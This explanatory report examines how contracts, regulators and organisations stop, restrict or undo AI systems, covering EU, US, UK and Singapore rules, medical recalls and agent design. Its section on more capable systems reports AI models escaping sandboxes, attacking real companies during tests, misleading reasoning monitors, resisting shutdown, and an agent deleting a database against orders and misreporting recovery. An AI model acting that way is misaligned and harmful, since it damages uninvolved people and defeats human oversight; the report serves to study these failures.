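A signed exit clause shows that lawyers thought about stopping, but not that anyone stops sooner because of it. The most direct measure is the time between learning of a serious fault and restricting or stopping the system, compared across contracts with and without a given exit right. Researchers would also need to know how often customers used the right and whether they mentioned it in negotiations, since a clause that leads a vendor to repair a fault in a week has worked even if nobody invokes it.

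Comparing organisations that have good exit clauses with those that don't would be misleading. An organisation that negotiates a good exit clause probably also has better monitoring and a fallback, so it would stop faulty systems sooner even without the clause. The GSA clause allows a better comparison because it applies to new contracts. Researchers could compare similar agencies whose contracts fell just before and just after October 19, since the tender date often has little to do with how careful an agency is.

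If 5% of customers without a clause letting them stop using an AI system withdraw it in a given year, and 10% of those with the clause do, a study would need about 430 contracts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pauses and restrictions are more common than withdrawals, so a study that also counted them could be smaller.

M-25-21 allows another test because it set a deadline of April 2026. Researchers could use agencies' published inventories of AI uses to check what happened to each high-impact use that lacked the minimum practices a few months before that date. The agency might have made it comply, ended it, obtained a waiver or decided that it was not high-impact. If agencies reclassified most of these uses, the rule changed their paperwork more than how they used AI.

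The Data Act ends switching charges in January 2027, so a study could compare how many customers switch before and after that date. If more customers move afterwards, the charges were holding some of them back. If the number barely changes, the obstacle is more likely to be early-termination penalties or the work of rebuilding around a new model. A survey could separate these two by asking customers who considered leaving but stayed what penalties they would have faced and how much rebuilding they would have had to do.

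## Do regulators make organisations able to stop?

A good contract lets the retailer stop its agent but never requires it to. Regulation can require it, though people tend to confuse three different measures. A duty to be able to stop applies before anything has gone wrong, and might require a stop button or a tested plan for working without the system. A duty to stop applies once somebody has seen a danger. A power to order a stop lets an authority step in when the organisation doesn't act.

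The power to order a shutdown works best when combined with a requirement to keep a fallback. An authority may be able to order a hospital to switch off its AI, but the hospital may be unable to do so safely if nobody required it to keep a fallback.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines the two duties with the power. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because handling complaints isn't on the list. If the retailer also used AI to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk.

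Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that builds a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, to design it so that the people overseeing it can override its output and halt it safely. The stop button in the EU's model contract clauses for buying AI comes from this article.

If a provider has reason to think that a system it has released breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and to tell deployers. In the Act, withdrawal only keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it out of use where it is already running. A vendor could therefore truthfully announce that it had withdrawn a hiring tool while every existing customer went on using it.

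Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system and assign people with the training and authority to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the national authority without undue delay. It doesn't have to wait for proof. But the Act takes its definition of "risk" from product safety law, so the danger to people's health, safety or fundamental rights must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. A hiring tool that occasionally misread a CV would probably not qualify, but one that marked down women probably would.

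Article 73 requires the vendor to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The vendor normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, but ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could obscure the cause. This discourages the vendor from patching the fault before reporting it, but does not stop it from switching the system off.

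Article 79 gives national authorities the power to order a stop. An authority must evaluate a system if it has good reason to think the system presents a risk. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Suppose the retailer's hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 applicants a week. A deadline of 15 working days would allow another 600 wrongful rejections, on top of those during the evaluation, so most of the protection has to come from the retailer's own duty to suspend the tool.

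A deployer's duty to suspend a system under Article 26 of the EU AI Act depends on what the deployer notices. One that monitors badly will rarely have a reason to suspend anything, although bad monitoring is itself a breach. The Act also has no general requirement for deployers to keep a fallback. For example, hospitals use AI to decide which emergency patients to see first, which the Act treats as high-risk. A hospital that suspended such a system would have complied with Article 26 even if its patients then waited twice as long.

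A common duty could still ease the competition problem described earlier, in which the retailer and its rival each lost €20,000 more by pausing than by carrying on, whatever the other did. An expected fine of more than €20,000 would make pausing the better choice for both. If the authority caught one firm in ten, the fine would have to exceed €200,000. The Act's maximum for deployers that break Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small firms). This leaves plenty of room for a deterrent fine, though catching one firm in ten would be harder than setting the fine high enough.

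### The new dates

The duties in Articles 14, 20 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the amending law postpones the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles.

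| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14, 20 and 26, for stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring and education | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14, 20 and 26, for AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Articles 73 and 79 | August 2, 2026, though with little effect so far |

Articles 73 and 79 are in a later chapter and, like most of the Act, keep the general starting date. But the duty to report incidents concerns high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among the postponed sections, so there seems to be little to report before December 2027. Authorities can already evaluate a system they believe to be dangerous, but they have far fewer breaches to find until the main requirements apply.

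The delay could have lasting effects because more systems can reach the market before the rules start. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply. A company that buys a hiring tool in 2027 might never have a duty under Article 26 to suspend its use if the tool's design stays largely the same.

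One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026. The rest are still in development, so vendors have no agreed European standard for checking their stop buttons.

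Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could be equally dissatisfied, because deployers now have 16 more months without a duty to suspend a dangerous high-risk system.

Besides loosening the law, the amendments add new categories of prohibited AI and give a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new prohibitions have applied since December 2, 2026. Any organisation still using such a system must stop, even if no one has noticed an incident.

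### Exit plans in European banks

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has set binding rules on leaving a technology supplier for European banks, insurers and other financial firms. It covers digital services in general, which should include a language model that a bank uses over the internet.

When such a service supports a critical or important function, the bank must have a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and work out how to move to them without interrupting its business. The contract must give the bank the right to leave in certain circumstances, including a significant breach or evidence that the supplier manages its own risks poorly. It must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period and to return the bank's data in an accessible format.

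Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms do not commit them to helping customers leave. A bank that wanted to use either company's models for a critical function would have to negotiate better terms. DORA gives the bank a good argument, because the supplier's competitors face the same demand.

DORA mainly covers suppliers that fail or whose service gets worse, but a model can be always available and still give customers bad advice. An exit plan may also take months to carry out, while a bank with a faulty payments agent needs to stop it the same day. Of DORA's requirements, the one to identify alternatives helps most in this urgent case, provided that the bank can bring an alternative into use quickly.

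As a last resort, supervisors can also require banks to suspend a service until its supplier has dealt with the risk, if the EU has designated that supplier as critical. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This power may cover a bank that uses a language model through one of those clouds, but it doesn't cover a bank that buys the same model directly from a company that isn't on the list.

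### US guidance leaves out generative AI

American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers older kinds of AI, such as a statistical model that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that explains the score to the applicant.

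Even where the guidance applies, it does not oblige banks to do much. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply. When a model performs badly, the guidance suggests that banks consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. The 2011 guidance that it replaced came close to imposing a duty to stop. It advised banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until they had fixed the deficiencies.

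A column in American Banker concluded that the regulators had left bankers to sort out many questions about AI agents themselves. The OCC has since partly filled that gap. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of November 4, announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". In the framework, the OCC (2026) advises examiners to look at what could happen if a system fails instead of how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

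Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the framework, a bank "may" document and test how it would suspend a system, keep working and recover when the use is more consequential or autonomous. The law firm points out that the framework creates no enforceable requirements or supervisory expectations. A bank could therefore skip the testing without breaching the framework.

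Regulators can still act against "unsafe or unsound" practices under older banking law, and these may include bad management of models, according to the April guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners don't need new rules because they can use the tools they already have. Some politicians doubt that examiners are free to use them. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks.

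In June 2026, sources told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks whether they had controls such as kill switches, and what they would do if a system failed. The regulators were "not yet being prescriptive", according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), the report as carried by The Financial Express. By October, the questions included whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. Even without a rule, a bank has a good reason to build a kill switch if it would otherwise have to tell its examiner in writing that it has none.

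State regulators matter too, because they supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may choose to use. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want to go further and have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year leaving AI agents out of their guidance.

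### The UK and Singapore

British financial regulators have no rulebook for AI and apply their general rules to it. One of these rules may be more useful for stopping an AI system than anything written about AI. It requires banks to identify their important services, such as payments, and set a limit on how long each could be disrupted before customers suffered intolerable harm. Since the end of March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

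Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check every payment for fraud, and has decided that its customers can go without payments for at most 24 hours. Having to switch off the model without warning is surely a plausible scenario. If staff and older software would need three days to restore payments safely, the bank breaks the rule, however good its written plan is. The rule amounts to a duty to have a working fallback, whether the bank or the vendor stops the model.

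Larger British banks also follow model risk principles, in effect since May 2024, under which they should be able to restrict the use of a deficient model. Regulators can impose requirements on an individual firm, including a restriction on its business. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are now pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI-specific guidelines for all financial institutions, covering lists of AI systems in use, risk assessments, human oversight, testing and monitoring. Shadow AI Watch, a small website and a rather weak source, states that the authority published AI guidance in March 2026 and that the UK had nothing comparable at the end of April. The authority's guidelines are not law, but when it judges how risky a firm is, it can consider whether the firm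 has disregarded them.

Banks in Singapore get more specific regulatory advice about AI than banks in London, but London banks face a stricter test of whether they can operate without AI.

### Do 72% of banks lack a kill switch?

In June 2026, the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) suggested that most American banks couldn't stop their AI. The article reported on a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks. The full results are in Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). In April 2026, the company surveyed 230 US banking professionals at banks ranging from small community lenders to institutions with more than $50 billion in assets. About 60% of respondents were directors, vice-presidents or top executives.

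Survey respondents chose one of four answers to the question "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Reporting AI failures to regulators got 38% and kill-switch protocols got 34%. The other 28% chose putting things right for customers or preparing for attacks.

The headline presents the sum of the first two figures as the share of banks that lack both things. But respondents only ranked their own bank's weaknesses. A bank with an excellent kill switch counts towards the 34% if everything else it does is even better, and a bank with no kill switch doesn't count if its failure reporting is worse. If all 230 people had answered at random, about half would have chosen one of these two options. The figures are also shares of respondents, some of whom may work for the same bank.

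Wolters Kluwer (2026) encouraged the misreading by writing in its press release that 34.35% of respondents said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The survey had not asked whether they were in place. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, correctly described the result as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared.

About a third of bankers rank the kill switch as the weakest part of incident response, and they have little reason to exaggerate this weakness. If the sample was representative, the true share is probably between 28% and 41%. Finding out how many banks lack a kill switch would require asking each bank whether it has one, which systems it covers and when staff last used it.

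When asked for the main reason their bank adopts "safe AI", 37% of survey respondents named reducing risk and 30% named regulatory compliance. That difference is 15 people and could easily be chance. Regulation appears to be one of the two main motives, even in a country whose current guidance excludes generative AI.

### Recalls and planned changes in medicine

Medical regulators have long experience with product recalls. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device. A company that finds a dangerous fault usually recalls the product voluntarily. If it refuses, the FDA can order a recall when serious injury or death is reasonably likely. The word "recall" is misleading for software, because it can mean either removing a product or correcting it. A company can recall a program by sending hospitals an update, and the hospitals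 may keep using the program throughout.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices, or about 6%. The most common problem was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation. This is the best evidence in any sector that a reporting system finds faulty AI after release and gets companies to act, though it doesn't show how many hospitals switched the devices off.

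Companies also want to improve their software without asking for permission each time. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker of a program that spots lung tumours might plan to retrain it every three months and to release the new version only if it finds at least 92% of tumours in a fixed set of scans. If a version finds 90%, the maker can't release it under the plan.

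Such a plan has the advantage of putting a small stopping rule in place before each release, and it may also help a company repair a fault sooner. But the hospital has to work with a series of versions of the approved device, and staff may have only just learned what mistakes one version makes when the next arrives. Whether the hospital can return to the previous version depends on what the maker offers. The FDA can require a plan to include notification if the device doesn't work as intended, so the hospital would at least know when to consider stopping.

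### A sepsis alert that nurses stopped

A hospital can also stop a system without a regulator. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, supplies the model. COVID-19 had changed which patients were in the hospital and why they had fevers, and the model was raising too many alarms. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, credit the decision to the hospital's committee for clinical AI.

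The problem extended beyond Michigan. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

Michigan had both a body with authority to decide and a fallback, which the rules above try to create. Doctors and nurses had been diagnosing sepsis without the model for their whole careers, and the hospital had not used it long enough to change that.

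The case also shows that people notice false alarms more easily than missed cases. A separate study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), tested the model on the same hospital's records from before the pandemic. At a commonly used setting, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Nurses complained about unnecessary alarms because they heard every one, but no alarm sounded for the patients the model missed. A duty to monitor a system's results, like the one in the AI Act, is most valuable for detecting such missed cases.

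### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a trial that loosens oversight in stages. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), an AI system from Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams and other treatments applied to the skin. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines.

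| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample each week |

The order of the stages is sensible because the state will have some evidence about how often the system goes wrong by the time it reaches the third. The physician can prevent harm during the first stage, can only correct it during the second, and may never see it in the third. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no harmful error, the rate of such errors is probably below about 3%. If the first 500 contain none, the rate is probably below 0.6%, the same limit as in the retailer's test on old complaints.

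The third stage lasts longest, and how well it protects patients depends on how many cases physicians check. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and an update causes it to make a harmful mistake in 1% of cases. The chance that a week's sample includes a mistake is only about 18%. Finding the first one would take five or six weeks on average, and by then about 11 patients would have received a harmful prescription. That risk is reasonable for acne creams, because a bad choice usually causes irritation and the patient can stop using the cream, but the same sample would be far too small for blood thinners.

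A staged permission is also easy to reverse. For example, the state could return the system to full physician approval after two harmful errors in a month, or after any change of model. This restriction would be ready to use, and everyone would know how to operate it because physicians have done it before.

### Have the rules stopped anything?

| | Duty to be able to stop | Duty to stop | Power to order a stop |
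|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI | Stop function, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Suspension by the deployer and correction by the vendor, from the same dates | Yes, but few breaches to find yet |
| EU, finance | Tested exit plans for critical functions | Nothing specific to AI | Last-resort suspension of a critical supplier's service |
| US, banks | Nothing binding for generative AI | General rule against unsafe practices | Yes, under general banking law |
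| UK, banks | Ability to keep important services within set limits | Restrictions on deficient models at larger banks | Yes, firm by firm |
| US, medical devices | Depends on the device | Recalls, mostly voluntary | Compulsory recall for serious dangers |

The AI Act's main duties haven't taken effect yet, so they can't have caused any AI system to be stopped. But European authorities have stopped AI systems under other laws. Italy's privacy regulator issued an order against ChatGPT under data protection law in 2023 and moved to block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025.

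One of the fastest orders came from a regulator that had issued a permit. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, and within two more days the company had paused its driverless cars across the country. The department didn't have to prove a case in court first, because Cruise needed the department's permission to operate driverless cars. Utah has similar power over Nolla Health. The retailer's refund agent doesn't need a license, so no authority could stop it by suspending one.

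Orders can also come much too late to protect the people a system harms. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had already stopped using the technology in 2020. The order was still useful because it kept the company from starting again and served as a warning to other retailers.

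In banking, the effect of regulation is almost impossible to see from outside because what examiners tell a bank is confidential. If an examiner had told a bank to switch off an AI agent, the public would probably not know. American banks were reviewing their kill switches by November 2026, five months after news emerged that examiners were asking about them, but the available reports attribute the reviews to escapes by experimental models.

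The record shows that regulators can stop AI systems, and that medical companies regularly correct theirs under rules that require reporting. There is much less evidence that any rule has made an organisation better prepared to stop a system on its own initiative. Government review or legal challenge also ended many of the public systems that Redden and colleagues counted, but there too, outsiders mostly forced the stop.

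The AI Act's postponement gives researchers a chance to test whether a legal duty makes organisations suspend AI systems. Deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems will have to suspend dangerous ones from December 2027, but deployers of high-risk AI in regulated products won't have that duty until August 2028. Researchers could record how often each group suspends a system before and during those eight months. If suspensions rise only in the first group, the duty is probably the cause. Researchers would have to start collecting the figures well before December 2027 and ask deployers directly, because deployers won't have to report suspensions until the duty to suspend takes effect.

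### Paperwork instead of drills

Critics object that rules like these reward organisations for describing how they would stop an AI system rather than for being able to stop one. An examiner can read 40 banks' plans in the time it takes to watch one bank carry out a drill. Suppose one bank spends 50 hours writing a thorough plan, while another spends ten hours writing a short plan and 40 hours switching off its fraud model to see what breaks. The first bank will look better in a document review but will handle a real incident worse.

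In a survey of 950 business executives by the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton (2026), banks were more likely than companies in any other industry to say that their AI controls were untested. Banks are among the most heavily regulated companies in the survey, so regulation has evidently not made them test their controls. It may have made them more honest, though, because a banker who deals with auditors every month is probably more aware of which controls nobody has tested.

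The AI Act is open to the same criticism. Most vendors of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so a stop button may reach a hospital without anyone outside the vendor having tested it. Deployers must give overseers training and authority, but the Act doesn't require deployers to practise stopping the system.

The objection is weaker against DORA and the British rules, which call for testing. But a test can be just a meeting where managers talk through what they would do. Such a meeting is useful because it can reveal that two departments each expect the other to call the vendor, but it won't show that the old fraud software no longer accepts the bank's data format.

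Drills can't replace documents, although a written plan alone doesn't show that an organisation can stop a system. An organisation has to record which systems it has and who may stop them before it can run a drill, and an investigator will need those records afterwards. Michigan's committee could act in April 2020 partly because the hospital had already settled who made such decisions.

A regulator could correct this with little effort by having its examiners ask when the bank last switched the system off, how many minutes that took, what share of the normal work the fallback handled and how many errors it made. A bank can't answer these questions from a plan, and the answers are short enough for an examiner to compare 40 banks. In January 2026, a committee of the British parliament made the more ambitious recommendation that regulators run stress tests built around AI.

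Compulsory drills would do some harm. If a bank's fallback catches 10% less fraud than its AI, every hour of practice loses money, and a regulator that required full drills every month would impose those losses on customers to guard against an event that may never happen. Small banks would also find drills much harder to staff than large banks would. Regulators could reasonably require full drills only for systems whose sudden loss would interrupt payments or endanger patients.

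## Does withdrawal work on more capable systems?

A bank that can switch off its fraud model in ten minutes is well prepared for a fault that does its damage over several days, but ten minutes may be too long with a more capable agent. In the harm model used earlier, the damage depends on how fast an agent does harm, how long people take to notice and stop it, and how much of the damage is irreversible. Greater capability changes all three, sometimes for the better.

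### Faster agents with rarer errors

An agent that handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes ten errors a day. A successor that handles 10,000 cases a day and gets 0.2% wrong makes 20. Its error rate is a fifth of the old agent's, but it does harm twice as fast, so staff have to stop it in half the time to keep the damage the same.

Staff will probably take longer to find a more capable agent's errors, because they are rarer. Suppose the old agent handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 1% wrong, while the new one handles 10,000 and gets 0.2% wrong. If staff check 100 randomly chosen cases a day, they will first find an error by the old agent after about a day, when it has made ten. With the new agent, this will take about five days, and it will have made 100. The number of errors made before staff find one depends only on the share of cases they check, which has dropped from 10%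 to 1%. Checking 10% of the new agent's work would mean reading 1,000 cases a day, which few teams could do carefully.

AI companies therefore use other AI systems to watch their fastest agents. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), such monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof that the agent is dangerous.

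In the last step, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The three steps together take just over an hour, compared with 8.5 hours for the retailer.

Even an hour can be too long to wait before stopping a capable system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post some results only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website as well. Earlier models had stopped at the same barrier. Since each step of a long task can look acceptable by itself, OpenAI now uses a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the task.

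### Incidents found months later

Staff can also miss a problem because nobody is monitoring the system. In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four such incidents, involving seven test runs. In each, the prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

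Anthropic learned of these incidents by searching its records afterwards. It disclosed three of them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI reported a breakout by its own models. That first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a fourth incident, from January, that came to light only in August. A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as severe. A kill switch that works in 35 seconds would not have helped with the January incident, because the run had ended about seven months before anyone knew about it.

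Anthropic then checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5. They rated the model's actions as harmless because it had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they called the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because of what the models had written. By September, the company had concluded that the models were misreading evidence in ways that let them carry on.

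More capable models are not always more reckless. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both figures are weak evidence about real use. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

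An organisation can't count on an agent to notice its own mistake. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack by itself once it recognised that its target was real, but when researchers reran the model from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued.

### When stopping costs more

As an agent takes on more work, doing without it becomes more expensive, even if staff still have the skill to take over. A pause therefore needs a stronger warning to justify it. Suppose a two-hour pause would prevent €50,000 of harm if the alarm is real. If the fallback costs €600 an hour, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a real alarm is above 2.4%. If the agent does five times as much work and the fallback costs €3,000 an hour, the chance has to be above 12%. A manager could then sensibly ignore warnings with a 10% chance of being real, but on average one in ten of them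 would be a real incident that the manager let through.

An agent that does five times as much work may also do five times as much harm, in which case the threshold stays at 2.4%. The problem is therefore worst when an agent has become essential but its typical fault is no more harmful than before.

The previous model is often the least disruptive fallback. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they met a barrier, so returning to one would remove a danger that came with the newer model's persistence while allowing much of the work to continue. But some tasks may be possible only with the new model.

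Agents also need a harmless way to give up. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered other organisations' systems when it could not abort its task. A command that ends the task and calls a person would take almost no effort to provide.

In laboratory tests, some models have occasionally interfered with attempts to shut them down, but it is unclear how often they would do so in ordinary use.

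### Damage inside and outside one organisation

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. According to the agent's output, a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data.

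No kill switch could have prevented the deletion, which was over before anyone could react. The data survived because a copy existed and Lemkin didn't accept the agent's account of the damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

Lemkin could restore everything because the damage stayed on one platform, where he had access to a copy. In Anthropic's incidents, the damage spread to organisations that had not agreed to be part of a test. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then reached a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

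If Anthropic had switched off all its models at that moment, the package would still have been on 15 machines that Anthropic doesn't control. The company that lost records could restore them only if it had kept a copy. Anthropic can delete the data that Opus 4.7 downloaded, but the people concerned have to trust that it has done so. Anthropic has notified everyone affected and given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate.

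Other companies have had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed that its AI had entered three companies' systems, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

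Published information is just as hard to take back. OpenAI quickly closed a public post that its long-running model had made, but other people had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries in a public programming contest cited it. This was harmless because the post contained a useful technique, but a customer list would have spread in the same way.

### Building in a way back

An organisation may stop an agent too late, so it needs ways to reverse what the agent has done. Suppose the retailer has overcharged some customers for delivery and asks its agent to put this right. The agent has to find the orders, correct the accounts, pay the refunds and email the customers.

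The retailer can begin with a trial run, in which software lists the changes the agent would make without making them. If the manager expected 400 refunds and the list contains 4,000, the fault has been found before any money is paid out. The agent shouldn't have credentials for the payment system during the trial, so that a mistake in the set-up cannot lead to real refunds.

Before the real run, ordinary software takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the accounts. It has to be stored where the agent cannot reach it, because otherwise the agent could delete it along with the database. If the software takes a new snapshot after every 100 accounts, restoring one will erase less of other people's work.

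The next protection is delayed commitment, such as the one-day queue for refunds described earlier. The delay has to be longer than the time staff need to notice a fault and act on it. If that takes eight hours, a one-hour delay is nearly useless. A delay works equally well against fast and slow agents. If every refund is held for 24 hours, it doesn't matter whether the agent filled the queue in a day or in ten seconds, provided that somebody checks the queue. In return, the retailer gives up some of the agent's speed.

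The retailer can prepare compensating actions for steps that can't wait. The idea comes from *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), a database paper that divides a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gives each step a prepared remedy, C₁, C₂, and so on. If the job fails after step j, the system carries out the remedies in reverse order, from Cⱼ back to C₁. The retailer could reverse a refund by issuing a new bill, and a correction to an account by restoring the old entry. The retailer should write the remedies before the agent starts and have ordinary software run them, since the agent itself may have failed.

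A spending limit restricts whatever gets past these measures. It has to apply to the whole job, not to each agent, because an agent that can start 20 helpers, each with a limit of €1,000, can spend €20,000.

The final measure is human approval for irreversible steps, which here are the emails to customers. A manager could approve the wording and the recipient list once, in a few minutes, instead of approving 400 messages individually.

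Researchers have begun to build undo into agents themselves. *STRATUS* (2025), from the University of Illinois and IBM, is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud software. After each attempted repair, the system checks whether the software has got worse. If it has, an undo agent reverses the attempt and the group tries something else. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier systems. The tests compared whole systems, so undo may account for only part of the gain, but the result suggests that being able to undo actions can make an agent more useful as well as safer.

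*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) tested a layer of software that intercepts risky commands and restores the earlier state when something fails. In the tests, the layer intercepted every high-risk command and reversed every failed one. It made each operation about 14.5%, or 1.8 seconds, slower, which is a small delay for protection against a case like Lemkin's. However, all the effects in these tests were inside systems the researchers controlled, and neither method could have recalled a package from 15 strangers' computers.

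### Sorting five office actions

An organisation can decide which protection to use by asking what it would take to undo each action. An office agent might perform these five:

| Action | Can the office undo it? | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a shared draft | Yes, from the saved version | Snapshot |
| Invite colleagues to a meeting | Nearly, by cancelling, though people may have changed their plans | Limit on the number of invitations |
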